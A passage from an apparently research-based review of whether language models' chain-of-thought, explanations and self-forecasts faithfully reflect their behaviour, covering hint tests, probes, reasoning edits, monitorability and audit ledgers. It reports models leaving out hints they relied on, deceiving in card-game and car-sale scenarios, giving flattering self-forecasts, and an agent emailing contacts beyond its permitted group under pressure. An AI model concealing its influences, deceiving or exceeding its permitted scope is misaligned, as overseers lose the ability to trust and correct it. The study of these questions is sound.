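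Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, reports a lower rate, but on a different measure. Across 11 models given an ordinary prompt, the reasoning mentioned a misleading hint in 20.7% of all trials. These include trials in which the model ignored the hint and answered correctly, so its reasoning had no need to mention the hint.

When Mehta then asked the models whether they had noticed any hints, they answered yes in 99.4% of cases. Mehta takes this as evidence that the models perceived the hints and chose not to report them. But the follow-up question came later in the same conversation and specifically mentioned "hints, suggested answers, or metadata". A model could have found the hint by processing the question again at that point, so its answer doesn't show what influenced its earlier reasoning.

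Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no clear difference (21.8%). Telling them to look for hints and report them raised the rate to 100%, but 68.2% of responses to questions without any hint also counted as reporting one. Some of these false alarms may come from the scoring, which looked for words such as "hint" and so could count "I see no hints" as a report. The instruction also lowered accuracy by 15.9 percentage points and made the models follow the misleading hints 23.7 points more often. Asking models to disclose their use of hints can therefore change how they use them.

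Researchers also disagree about how often recent models follow hints, and so about whether hint tests still work on them. In September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor.

A rationale that leaves out a hint the model used is incomplete, but the reasoning in it may still have affected the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) reports that when a model was given a hint, its written reasoning had a significant causal effect on the answer even when it never mentioned the hint. The paper's explanation is that hints work in different ways. A tag that states the answer leaves the reasoning little to do except justify it, whereas a subtle pattern of black squares can influence the reasoning, which then influences the answer.

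### Predicting the answer before the reasoning

If a model makes a choice before producing a rationale, some trace of the choice should exist before it writes anything. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked for this trace with *probes*, small classifiers trained to predict something from the numbers inside a model. They gave three small open-weight models questions with hints and kept only the cases where the reasoning did not explicitly mention the hint. The probe read the model's internal state just before the first word of reasoning and predicted whether the model would switch to the hinted answer.

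They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen switch above a randomly chosen case without one. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect ranking gives 100%. The probes scored between 65% and 82%. A narrower task was to tell real switches from cases where the model would have picked the hinted option anyway. The probes did about as well on this as GPT-5-nano did after reading the whole chain of thought.

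A probe could score this well without detecting a choice the model had already made. A model is more likely to follow a hint when it doesn't know the answer, so a probe that detected only the model's uncertainty, or the answer it would have given without the hint, would predict many of the switches. The reasoning could still have determined whether the model switched in each case. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open whether the features their probes use play any causal part.

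They also trained probes to identify which option the hint had named. For Qwen-3-8B on one set of questions, the probes' accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell almost to chance (25%) in the middle, and rose to 95% near the end. This pattern fits a model that uses the hint a second time at least as well as one that carries a finished choice through from the start.

A model's statements can also change while other internal signals stay much the same. Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, gave models maths problems, many of them unsolvable because a fact was missing or contradictory. One probe predicted whether the problem was solvable, and another predicted whether the model would say so. For Gemma-4-31B, a prompt that strongly suggested the problem might be unsolvable flipped only the second probe's prediction in 55.2% of cases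 and only the first probe's in 8.4%. Xiros and colleagues call the first signal "knowledge", but they trained that probe on the correct labels, so it may pick up features of the problem that the model never uses.

### Editing the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's written reasoning affected its answers. They took a 175-billion-parameter model's reasoning on eight multiple-choice tasks, cut it off after each sentence, and made the model answer immediately. The full reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three science tasks, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems.

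Lanham and colleagues also edited the model's reasoning. In one question, 30% of an imaginary population own a television, 24% of those owners have at least four, and the model must find the share of the whole population that has at least four. It had correctly calculated 7.2%. When the researchers changed "24%" to "20%" in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and picked 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues describe this as choosing the closest option, although 7.2% is slightly closer. The edit changed the answer, so the answer depended at least partly on the written reasoning.

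Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots made the model no more accurate than giving it no reasoning, so extra computing time alone did not explain the benefit. Rewording the reasoning made little difference, which is evidence against the model encoding hidden information in the phrasing. But the model could rely on its reasoning without becoming much more accurate. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%, yet the answers depended on the reasoning more than they did in any other task except AQuA.

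Larger models generally relied less on their reasoning, probably because they could do more of these tasks without it. A model's reliance on its written reasoning can therefore change with the task and with its ability, even if its honesty stays the same.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, ran similar tests on an agent. They gave gpt-oss-20b a 9 × 9 map with walls, a key, a locked door and a goal. The model wrote some reasoning, then moved one square left, right, up or down. They stopped the reasoning at many points, each time making the model choose a move immediately, and recorded the probability of each move.

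In one test, the model received the map from one decision and the opening part of its reasoning from another, where it had made a different move. On average, it gave the move from the other decision a probability of 60–67%, and the move it had originally made on this map only 13–17%. The swapped reasoning influenced its choice more than the map did. This may be partly because such reasoning often begins by describing the map, so the swap replaced the model's account of where it was as well as its plan.

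In another test they added a single sentence saying that the model's second-favourite move was correct. The effect depended on how strongly the model already favoured the move it eventually made:

| Probability of the eventual move before the edit | Share of cases in which the added sentence changed the choice |
|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

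A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases. The effects are strong, but the researchers made the model choose immediately after the added sentence. A model that could keep reasoning might have noticed that the suggested move led into a wall.

The same experiments offer some support for the view that the choice comes first. The forced choice typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, the model also announced its move in the text, and in 99.87% of them its preference had settled before the announcement, by a median of 523 tokens. So the announcement usually reported a preference that already existed. The reasoning before it could still have created that preference, and the swap suggests that it was able to.

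Okcu and colleagues also edited the model's activations at a place where they could predict how settled its choice was. Pushing those activations towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, exactly as often as a random push of the same size. Replacing the model's entire internal state over the last 12 tokens of reasoning, at the best layer they tested, worked in 20.8% of cases. Editing a signal that a probe can use to predict a choice well may still do almost nothing to control that choice. These results don't show that the text matters and the internal state doesn't, because any edit to the text affects the model through its internal state. Other edits to the activations might also have worked.

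### Resampling from the model's own sentences

A swapped or inserted sentence may have an effect partly because it is out of place. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, avoid this problem by using only sentences the model wrote itself. They keep the model's reasoning up to a given sentence, have the model finish it 50 times, and count how many of the endings are deceptive. Then they add the model's next sentence and repeat the process. If 10 of 50 endings are deceptive before the sentence "I'll claim these are kings" and 30 of 50 after it, that sentence raised the rate by 40 percentage points. They treat any jump of more than 30 points as a point of commitment.

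Their four reasoning models faced situations that rewarded deception, such as a card game with false claims and the sale of a car with hidden defects. The share of deceptive runs with such a jump ranged from 16.0% for GPT-OSS-20B to 58.2% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The jumps came on average 57–67% of the way through the reasoning. In the other runs, the method found no single sentence with an effect that large. The probability of deception may have risen in smaller steps, or it may have been high from the start.

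The researchers kept only situations in which the same model sometimes deceived and sometimes didn't. That was sensible for finding turning points, but it excluded situations in which the prompt alone determines whether the model deceives, so the results can't show how common those situations are.

An evaluator could use the method on the coding agent by fixing its plan up to "update the handler", letting it continue 50 times, and then doing the same with "then run the tests" included. The difference in how often the agent runs the tests would measure what those words add for this agent on this task. But the agent would probably add "then run the tests" itself in many of the continuations from the shorter plan. To find out what happens when the plan doesn't mention tests, the evaluator would have to count the continuations without that step separately or prevent the agent from writing it.

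### From reasons to a decision, and from a decision to an action

A decision comes between a model's stated rationale and its action, and the link from rationale to decision can differ in strength from the link from decision to action. Wang (2026) measured both links in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, using language models that played Texas Hold'em poker. Under some prompts, the models wrote their decision on a labelled line just before acting.

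The action contradicted the labelled decision in 0.3% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 0.0% for DeepSeek-v4-pro. This resembles the auctions, where bidders nearly always bid close to the amount they had just named. When Wang used a program to extract the decision from the free text instead, the apparent rate of contradiction rose to between 22% and 33%. Most of that was measurement error, because the program often picked the wrong action from sentences that mention two, such as "I could call here, but raising is stronger".

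The link from reasons to decision was much weaker. Wang tested it only on Claude Haiku 4.5, which had to state its estimated chance of winning, the price of staying in relative to the pot, a rule for comparing the two, and its decision. The model's 791 decisions matched a simple reference strategy 60.6% of the time. In 65% of the errors that Wang could interpret, the model gave plausible numbers and the correct rule, then announced a decision that didn't follow from them.

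In one example, the model put its chance of winning at 0.42 and the price of calling at 0.25. Its rule was to raise if its chance of winning exceeded that price by more than 0.05, so it should have raised at anything above 0.30. It calculated the 0.30 threshold, wrote that 0.42 was "not significantly above" it, and called instead.

In 97% of these cases, the rule called for a raise and the model did something more cautious. Poor arithmetic would have produced errors in both directions. A general tendency towards caution explains the decisions better than the rule does. The caution may have been good poker, since raising with every modest advantage is a crude strategy and Wang's reference was never meant to be optimal. That wouldn't make the rationale any more accurate, because the stated rule still didn't determine what the model did.

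An evaluator who compared only the decision line with the action would have found them almost perfectly consistent and missed all of this. That consistency doesn't show that the decision line caused the action, because Wang did not test whether deleting or changing the line would change the action. The same tendency towards caution could have produced both.

### When a task cannot be done without writing

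The strongest argument for trusting written reasoning comes from how these models compute. For each token, information passes upwards through a fixed number of layers, and a result from a late layer can't return to an earlier one during that pass. To get the result back to the earlier layers, the model has to write it down as a token, which enters at the first layer when the model produces the next one. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) concludes that any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps has to pass through the chain of thought, which serves as the model's working memory.

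Suppose a model can find a fault only by tracing a value through twelve functions, where each step depends on the result of the last. If that is more than the model can do in a single pass, it can't have worked out the right repair before writing. The repair therefore depends on the text, and the model couldn't make it if the text were deleted.

The argument also explains why hint tests might exaggerate the problem. A model can follow "the answer is B" without any reasoning, so the reasoning it writes may be a rationalisation. Emmons and colleagues (2025) argued that the earlier failures all came from tasks that didn't require reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that, when the task did require reasoning, Emmons and colleagues found that a reader of it detected what they were looking for almost perfectly.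 Serious sabotage would probably take a good deal of planning, so this finding is a substantial reply to pessimism based on multiple-choice questions.

Korbak and colleagues add an important qualification. Some of the reasoning must appear in the text, but other relevant reasoning may not.

Bürger and colleagues looked for such cases in tasks that models couldn't do without writing. In one, Qwen3-8B had to choose among ten thyroid conditions from a patient's details and laboratory results. They counted the reasoning as necessary only if the model, when forced to answer immediately, gave the correct diagnosis less than 1% probability. Then they removed one detail at a time, such as the patient's sex, and measured how often the model still reached the correct diagnosis. If $p_1$ is the success rate with the detail and $p_0$ the rate without it, then the share of correct answers that depended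 on the detail is at least

$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}.$$

If the model is right in 60% of runs that include the patient's sex and 48% of runs that omit it, $R$ is 0.20, so at least a fifth of the correct answers in the runs that include it depended on it. The model's reasoning for at least a fifth of those answers should then mention sex as a factor.

On average, $R$ was at least 0.19 for the patient's sex and 0.24 for a field labelled "query on thyroxine", but the reasoning almost never presented either as a factor. A model judge decided whether the reasoning had done so. Its labels matched the researchers' own about 93–95% of the time, so its errors are too few to explain the result.

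One possible explanation was that the model used its reasoning for the difficult part, such as interpreting the laboratory values, and the patient's sex affected the answer separately at the end. To check, the researchers took reasoning that the model had written without knowing the patient's sex, up to the point where its answer had settled. They added the sex to the prompt, kept the reasoning and its internal state fixed, and asked for the answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect, and about 14% for the thyroxine field. The patient's sex therefore seems to have influenced the answer mostly by changing the reasoning. For instance, it may have made the model slightly more likely to consider one condition early, without the model ever writing why.

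In these cases the text was necessary, but the reasons it gave were incomplete. Bürger and colleagues suggest that these results differ from the earlier ones because the hidden factors need different amounts of reasoning. A patient's sex can bias many steps that are about something else, whereas a hidden scheme might need many consecutive steps devoted to it. They expect a factor of that kind to show up in the text, at least if training hasn't pushed the model to hide it, but they did not test this. Their models had at most 31 billion parameters, and none of the tasks involved misconduct.

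If they are right, an evaluator who reads the coding agent's reasoning has a fair chance of finding a twelve-step plan to steal passwords, but could easily miss a slight preference for one company's software that affects every choice the agent makes.

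## What self-reports predict about new cases

Someone may know that they always overpack for short trips without knowing why. They might wrongly blame the weather, but a friend could still rely on their prediction that they will overpack for the next trip. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), participants in experiments by Nisbett and Wilson (1977) confidently gave reasons that had not caused their choices.

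A model's description of itself can also predict its behaviour well without explaining it well. If the coding agent writes "I usually run the tests after changing login code", the prediction may be accurate even if the agent can't identify what makes it run them.

A true explanation can also be a poor forecast. Suppose the agent ran the tests because the user mentioned a recent outage, and it says so. This explanation gives the evaluator little idea of what the agent will do when nobody mentions an outage.

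### Predicting the answer to a changed question

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's explanation of one answer helps other models predict its answer to a related question. Suppose a model reads a description of a 45-year-old patient, answers that he doesn't have heart disease, and gives his age as the main reason. A second model sees the question and the answer, and predicts how the first would answer if the patient were 65, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers then put the changed question to the first model to see which predictions were right.

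Their measure, *normalized simulatability gain* (NSG), compares the predictors' accuracy $A$ with and without the explanation:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}.$$

If the predictors are right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, they gain 6 of a possible 20 points, so the NSG is 30%. A negative score means the explanations made the predictions worse.

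The questions came from seven public datasets. Three are medical (heart disease, diabetes and breast cancer), and the others cover income, bank marketing, employees who leave their jobs, and moral dilemmas about a vehicle that must hit one of two groups of people. Mayne and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of questions from each. They generally paired each record with another real one that differed in at most two features, because invented changes can produce medically implausible patients.

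Explanations from all 18 models helped the five predictors. The predictors' average accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model, and the NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. The NSG also varied by subject, from 6.0% for the moral dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes.

No explanation could have removed every error, because a model doesn't always give the same answer to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a predictor who always knew the most likely answer would reach an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. Predictors given the models' explanations reached about 35% for both, less than half of each estimated maximum. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects to judging an explanation from a single run, since a model's explanations, like its answers, can vary between runs.

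### An explanation that misled every predictor

In one of the moral dilemmas, GPT-5.2 had to choose between going straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It went straight, and explained that since the numbers were equal it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. From this explanation, a reader would expect it to go straight again if the men and women changed places, but it swerved, so the men died in both versions. Its explanation had not mentioned gender. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

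Mayne and colleagues call an explanation *highly misleading* when it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. Among the ten models whose results they list, the rate ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for the very small Qwen 3 0.6B, with GPT-5.2 at 7.7%. Each model answered each question only once, so some of these cases may come from an answer the model would rarely give.

In the income task, explanations were more likely to mislead when the changed feature was education or occupation, while changes in sex, race or age made almost no difference. These broader results don't support the idea, which the gender example might suggest, that misleading explanations mostly hide social bias. Mayne and colleagues think models have trouble describing how they use the facts most relevant to a task. That can't be the whole reason, because in the breast cancer data, the feature that most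 influenced the answers had no clear link to misleading explanations.

### Whether predictive value is faithfulness

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whichever model wrote it. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the average NSG.

| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
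|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, a model's own explanations helped predict its behaviour more than another model's explanations did. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of *privileged access*, meaning that a model has information about itself that an observer couldn't get from its inputs and outputs. But another model's explanations provided 88–95% of the benefit, so most of the predictive value came from a plausible account of why a model might give that answer, which an outsider could write.

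In their summary of the paper, Mayne and colleagues defend the word "faithfulness" by separating two meanings. An explanation has *causal* faithfulness if writing it helped produce the answer, and *explanatory* faithfulness if it accurately describes the reasoning, whether or not writing it had any effect. They study explanatory faithfulness. They expect models to do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which will make tests that require the explanation to have helped produce the answer less useful. They also note that newer models often ignore the misleading hints used in older tests.

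Their basic principle is that a faithful explanation should reveal how the model decides and so help an observer predict its behaviour. That seems right, but an explanation can also help without being faithful. Suppose a model judges patients mainly by blood pressure but says it uses age. If the older patient in a pair usually has higher blood pressure too, predictions based on age will often be right. An explanation could also help just by indicating that a case is borderline, since a small change might then flip the answer.

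A positive NSG is therefore some evidence that an explanation matches the process behind the answer, but much better evidence that the explanation helps predict the model's behaviour. Mayne and colleagues also acknowledge that their models had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, so the results may not apply to a model that has one.

### Forecasts about "you" and about AI in general

The explanations in that study came after the model had made a decision. A developer may instead want to ask a model in advance how often it would give in to pressure or break a rule. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested such forecasts on nine sets of behavioural tests. In one, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each academic subject when the user pushed back, and the model had to forecast those rates. They tested nine models from six labs, three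 of them both with and without reasoning.

Each model also answered the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". The table gives the average correlation between the forecast and measured rates, where 1 means the forecasts tracked the measured rates perfectly.

| What the model saw | Forecast about itself | Forecast about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
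| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Models forecast their own behaviour no better when the question was about them. Given only a description, Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would give in to pushback 0% of the time in every subject, so its forecasts couldn't help identify the subjects where it was more likely to give in. Forecasts also correlated almost as strongly with other models' behaviour as with the forecaster's own, with a difference of only 0.02. The average behaviour of the other models was a much better predictor than any of these forecasts, with a correlation of 0.53.

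Asking about "you" made the models' answers more flattering. Their estimates of their own rates of harmful behaviour were about 15 percentage points lower than their estimates for AI agents in general.

On some tests, the models all found the same subjects hard, so there was little for a model to know about itself. They differed most on two tests of whether an agent breaks a policy while using tools. On those two tests, models that saw the test questions forecast themselves better than a generic agent (0.11 against −0.09 on one, and 0.22 against 0.02 on the other). But the average of what other models said about themselves did about as well or better (0.24 and 0.21), so even these results don't clearly show self-knowledge.

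These results are closer to those of Mayne and colleagues than the two titles suggest. In both studies, most of the information in a model's statements that helped predict its behaviour would also have applied to other models. The remaining disagreement is over the small advantage of a model's own explanations. A model may be able to draw on a decision it has just made when explaining it, but has no such decision to draw on when forecasting a rate.

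### Claims a model can break

A model can also predict how it would respond to a particular input. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Behave as Claimed?*, introduced a benchmark, Behave as Claimed, in which models predict how they would respond to an altered input and are then tested on it. Most of the models did well on the original tasks but struggled to predict their own behaviour.

Newer models make such mistakes too. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered a maths problem with 623. Adding a short misleading statement to the prompt changed the answer to 622 in nine of ten trials for GPT-5.5 and all ten for Gemini. When asked whether that statement would change their answer, both models answered no.

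The raw share of correct forecasts can exaggerate how well a model predicts its own behaviour. If edits change only 5% of its answers, a model that always predicts "no change" will be right 95% of the time. Zeng and colleagues therefore score models on how much they improve on such a simple rule. Current models improve on it, but their forecasts are far from perfect, and the most capable models are not always the best forecasters.

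*Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared models' general beliefs with their choices in specific situations, using 1,225 pairs of questions. For example, one question asks whether all children should finish their education before starting work. The paired question asks what the model would do, as a careers counsellor, for a student struggling at school. The two answers matched in 76% of pairs for GPT-4 Turbo and 49% for Llama 2 7B Chat, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

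These models are now old. The "deeds" in the test are also multiple-choice answers, so the test compares a general statement with a more specific one. Some mismatches may be reasonable, since a counsellor can believe that students should finish school and still suggest another route to a particular student.

### Specific intentions and broad traits

Personality questionnaires cover even broader tendencies. The best-known ones measure the "Big Five" traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness, with items like "I see myself as someone who is cautious". Even in people, these traits rarely correlate above 0.20 with specific behaviour. The correlation is higher, about 0.47, for questions based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, which concerns a person's attitudes and intentions towards one particular action.

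In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) gave both kinds of questionnaire to 11 models. A specific item might be "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". The models then did four tasks measuring risk-taking in that game, sycophancy (going along with others' opinions), honesty about confidence, and implicit bias. Each model answered under about 54 combinations of settings and questionnaire versions. The correlations show whether a model's behaviour changed along with its answers, not whether models that called themselves cautious took fewer risks than others.

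When a model completed the questionnaire and the task in one conversation, its answers to the specific questions correlated with behaviour at 0.67 for honesty, 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.22 for risk-taking. The strongest correlations for Big Five traits on the same tasks were only 0.06 to 0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Kocielnik and colleagues describe the specific questions as reaching human-level accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.40. That average excludes implicit bias, where the correlation was −0.59. Including it lowers the average to 0.25. When a model reported a stronger intention to avoid bias, its answers were more stereotyped. The researchers had expected this reversal because people who try hard to suppress bias can show the same pattern. An evaluator who already knew about the reversal could still use the reports for prediction, by expecting more stereotyped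 answers when the reported intention was stronger.

The advantage of specific questions fits Kang and colleagues' suggestion that asking about a particular policy, rather than compliance in general, might have distinguished their models better.

### When the answer stays in the input

If the questionnaire and the task are in the same conversation, the model's input includes its questionnaire answers when it starts the task. These answers could affect its behaviour in the same way as a written plan. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations.

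| Task | Correlation in one conversation | Correlation in separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

For sycophancy, the link disappeared. The models gave fairly similar questionnaire answers in both set-ups (correlation 0.59), but their behaviour in one was unrelated to their behaviour in the other (−0.02). This is probably because each questionnaire asked about a particular policy, and models tend to adopt a policy they have just evaluated. For example, a model that has answered questions about agreeing with a group may then agree more. If so, the answers matched the behaviour because the questionnaire had changed it, and they would be little use for forecasting behaviour in a later conversation without the questionnaire.

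Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive link overall between questionnaire answers and behaviour when the two were measured in separate conversations. For Qwen 235B, the link fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Giving the models detailed characters to play made their questionnaire answers more consistent across conversations, but it didn't restore the link with behaviour in any of the other nine.

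A developer who wants to know how an agent will behave next month should ask it in one conversation and test it in another. If the developer plans to put the agent's answers into its instructions, results from asking and testing in the same conversation are more relevant, because the answers can influence the agent's behaviour in both cases.

### Separate directions for words and actions

A model's self-reports might not match its behaviour because the two prompts put the model in different states, or because the model computes the two differently. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these explanations in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* by using *steering*, which means adding a fixed pattern of numbers, called a direction, to the model's internal state. They could add the same direction at the same strength while the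 model answered a questionnaire and while it played a game.

Researchers studied risk-taking in four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models chose how many cards to flip in one game and how far to inflate a balloon in another, and answered two questionnaires. They built directions from three main kinds of material and counted how often each had a clearly larger effect than random directions.

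| Source of the direction | Changed behaviour | Changed self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a person's traits | 0 of 40 tests | 31 of 40 tests |
| The model's own choices in a game | 16 of 16 tests | Weak, inconsistent effects |
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a game | 11 of 16 tests | 24 of 32 tests |

Directions built from trait descriptions made a model describe itself as more of a risk-taker without making it take more risks. Directions built from the model's own choices did roughly the reverse. Instructions seemed to affect both self-description and behaviour, but much of their effect on behaviour came from cues such as "as many cards as possible". When the researchers removed such cues from the directions, 32% of the effect on behaviour remained.

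The directions for self-report and behaviour were also nearly independent. Removing whatever a behaviour direction shared with the self-report directions left 92–97% of its effect. By combining one direction of each kind, the researchers could push a model's words and actions the same way or opposite ways. Pushing them opposite ways worked in 69–89% of cases, depending on the model. Some models became more cautious in what they said while taking more risks.

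The separation may be less complete later in the computation. When the researchers removed directions from the models' internal states at every layer, the steering effects shrank more, perhaps because different directions rely on some of the same later steps. But the removal also disrupted the models' ability to answer, so it is unclear why the effects shrank more.

A model may not have a single "risk-taking" tendency to report. Directions built from a model's choices in one game kept only 7% of their effect in the other. An accurate description of how a model plays the card game might therefore give an evaluator almost no information about how it plays the balloon game.

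These findings matter for developers who want to train a model to be consistent by rewarding it when its self-reports match its behaviour. The model could earn the reward by separately learning to say it is cautious and to act cautiously. If later training made it more reckless, it might still call itself cautious. Kocielnik and colleagues argue that developers should check whether such training links self-reports to behaviour inside the model, as well as whether the outputs agree.

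One check would be to change the model's behaviour after the consistency training, without training its self-reports any further, and see whether the self-reports change too. In the words-and-deeds experiments, Xu and colleagues trained models to reverse either their stated beliefs or their chosen actions. Whichever they hadn't trained changed much less, and some of those changes were in the wrong direction.

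The steering study covers only one trait in fairly small models, and each measure of behaviour is a single decision. Self-reports might be more closely connected to behaviour in larger models, but testing this by steering requires access to a model's internal state, which most developers of frontier models don't give outside researchers.

### What models can learn about themselves

Training can give models some self-knowledge, at least about simple things. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict features of their own answers, such as the second character or whether a number would be even. They then trained a second model to predict the first, using the same information about the first model's answers. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time, though GPT-4o was the stronger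 model. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time.

Binder and colleagues also ran a version of the check described above. They took a GPT-4o model trained to predict its own behaviour and taught it to answer like Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any new training in self-prediction. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so they had at least partly followed the change.

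The advantage did not extend to the questions that matter most to an evaluator. Models predicted features of longer answers, such as the main character in a story, no better than guessing the most common result would. Llama predicted with 74.5% accuracy whether it would give in when challenged, but GPT-4o predicted this about Llama with 76.5% accuracy.

Models can also gain self-knowledge without being trained to describe themselves. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Betley and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on a behaviour could sometimes state what they had learned. One model trained on insecure code could say "The code I write is insecure", and models trained on risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking. Training on behaviour can therefore create a link between behaviour and self-reports that steering experiments did not find in ordinary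 models.

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) produced this kind of self-knowledge with a very small change to a model's weights. A single direction reproduced most of the effect, but different tasks had separate directions. So a model that can report that its code is insecure may still be unable to describe accurately how it handles money.

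Later studies disagree about whether models have privileged access to their own behaviour without special training. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have it, but that it doesn't carry over easily between models or tasks. Blandfort and Pawar found almost no sign of it on their behavioural tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the evidence mixed and cites a 2025 study by Song and colleagues in which models judged whether sentences were grammatical. A model's own judgements predicted the probabilities it gave those sentences no better than other models' judgements did.

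Zeng and colleagues trained three families of open-weight models to predict their own behaviour, using reinforcement learning to reward correct predictions. The models improved, including on some tasks outside their training. But tests across different models suggested that the improvement didn't depend on privileged access to their own workings, so the models may mostly have learned how language models in general respond to changes in a prompt.

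This kind of training can also change the behaviour it teaches the model to predict. Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on records of its behaviour improved some narrow predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the model partly described how it used to behave. Zeng and colleagues usually measured behaviour once, before training, because they assumed training would change it very little.

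## What an evaluator may claim

A stated plan can be useful in an audit even if it explains nothing about why the model acted. To find out whether the coding agent kept to its plan, an evaluator must be able to tell from the log if it didn't. That depends mostly on how people store and score the plan, and much less on whether the model is honest.

### Making a plan usable as an audit record

The evaluator has to store the plan before the first action it covers, with a timestamp from a clock the model doesn't control. Any later revision needs its own timestamp.

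Software can guarantee this order. *Intent-Driven Computing* (McCann, 2026) describes a programming language in which a program can't pay a refund or send an email directly. It can only produce a description of the action it proposes. The surrounding software compares the description with the operator's policy, records its decision in a ledger, and only then carries out the action or refuses it. A company whose agent handles refunds would have a record of every refund the agent proposed, including any that the software refused. McCann calls these descriptions "intents", but the word here means only a proposed action, and the ledger contains no information about motives.

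Nobody should be able to alter the stored copy unnoticed. McCann's ledger uses a *hash*, a short code that software computes from a piece of text and that changes if anyone changes the text. The code for record $r_k$ also depends on the code before it:

$$h_k = H(r_k \,\|\, h_{k-1}).$$

Here $H$ is the function that computes the code, and the two bars join two pieces of text. If someone edits the tenth record, the codes from the tenth onwards no longer match. McCann's claim that an outsider can verify the ledger without trusting the system that keeps it is true only if the outsider already has a recent code. An operator who controls the whole ledger could edit the tenth record and recompute every later code, and the ledger would look intact. Sending the latest code to an outside auditor each day would prevent this for all but the newest records.

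The plan must also be specific enough that an evaluator could find it false by checking the log. "I'll make sure the login works" is consistent with almost any log, but "I'll run the full test suite after my last edit" is false if the log has no such run.

A study of operators' instructions shows the same problem. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, Voroshilov (2026) simulated a small Hong Kong asset manager whose agent had to email quarterly updates to clients. One version of the agent's instructions limited the emails to contacts who were existing clients, counted as professional investors and had agreed to receive marketing. Only 14 of the 415 invented contacts met all three conditions. The other version said only that the agent "helps the team with client communications and quarterly reporting". No choice of recipients could clearly break that instruction, so Voroshilov scored both versions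 against the three conditions.

The evaluator should choose the scoring rule before seeing any results. When a manager sent the agent six messages pressing for more recipients, the agent with the specific instructions searched for people outside the permitted group in all 15 runs but emailed such people in only 4. The departure rate is 100% if a search counts as a departure and 27% if only an email does. Both rules are defensible, so an evaluator who chose between them afterwards could choose which rate to report.

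Finally, the log has to come from software rather than the model, and someone has to test that software. Voroshilov found that the simulation ignored misspelled field names, so a search meant to filter the contacts returned all of them. The first analysis also counted emails as sent when a safeguard had blocked them, which reversed one of the results. Voroshilov discarded 51 early runs because of such faults.

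### What a good record leaves open

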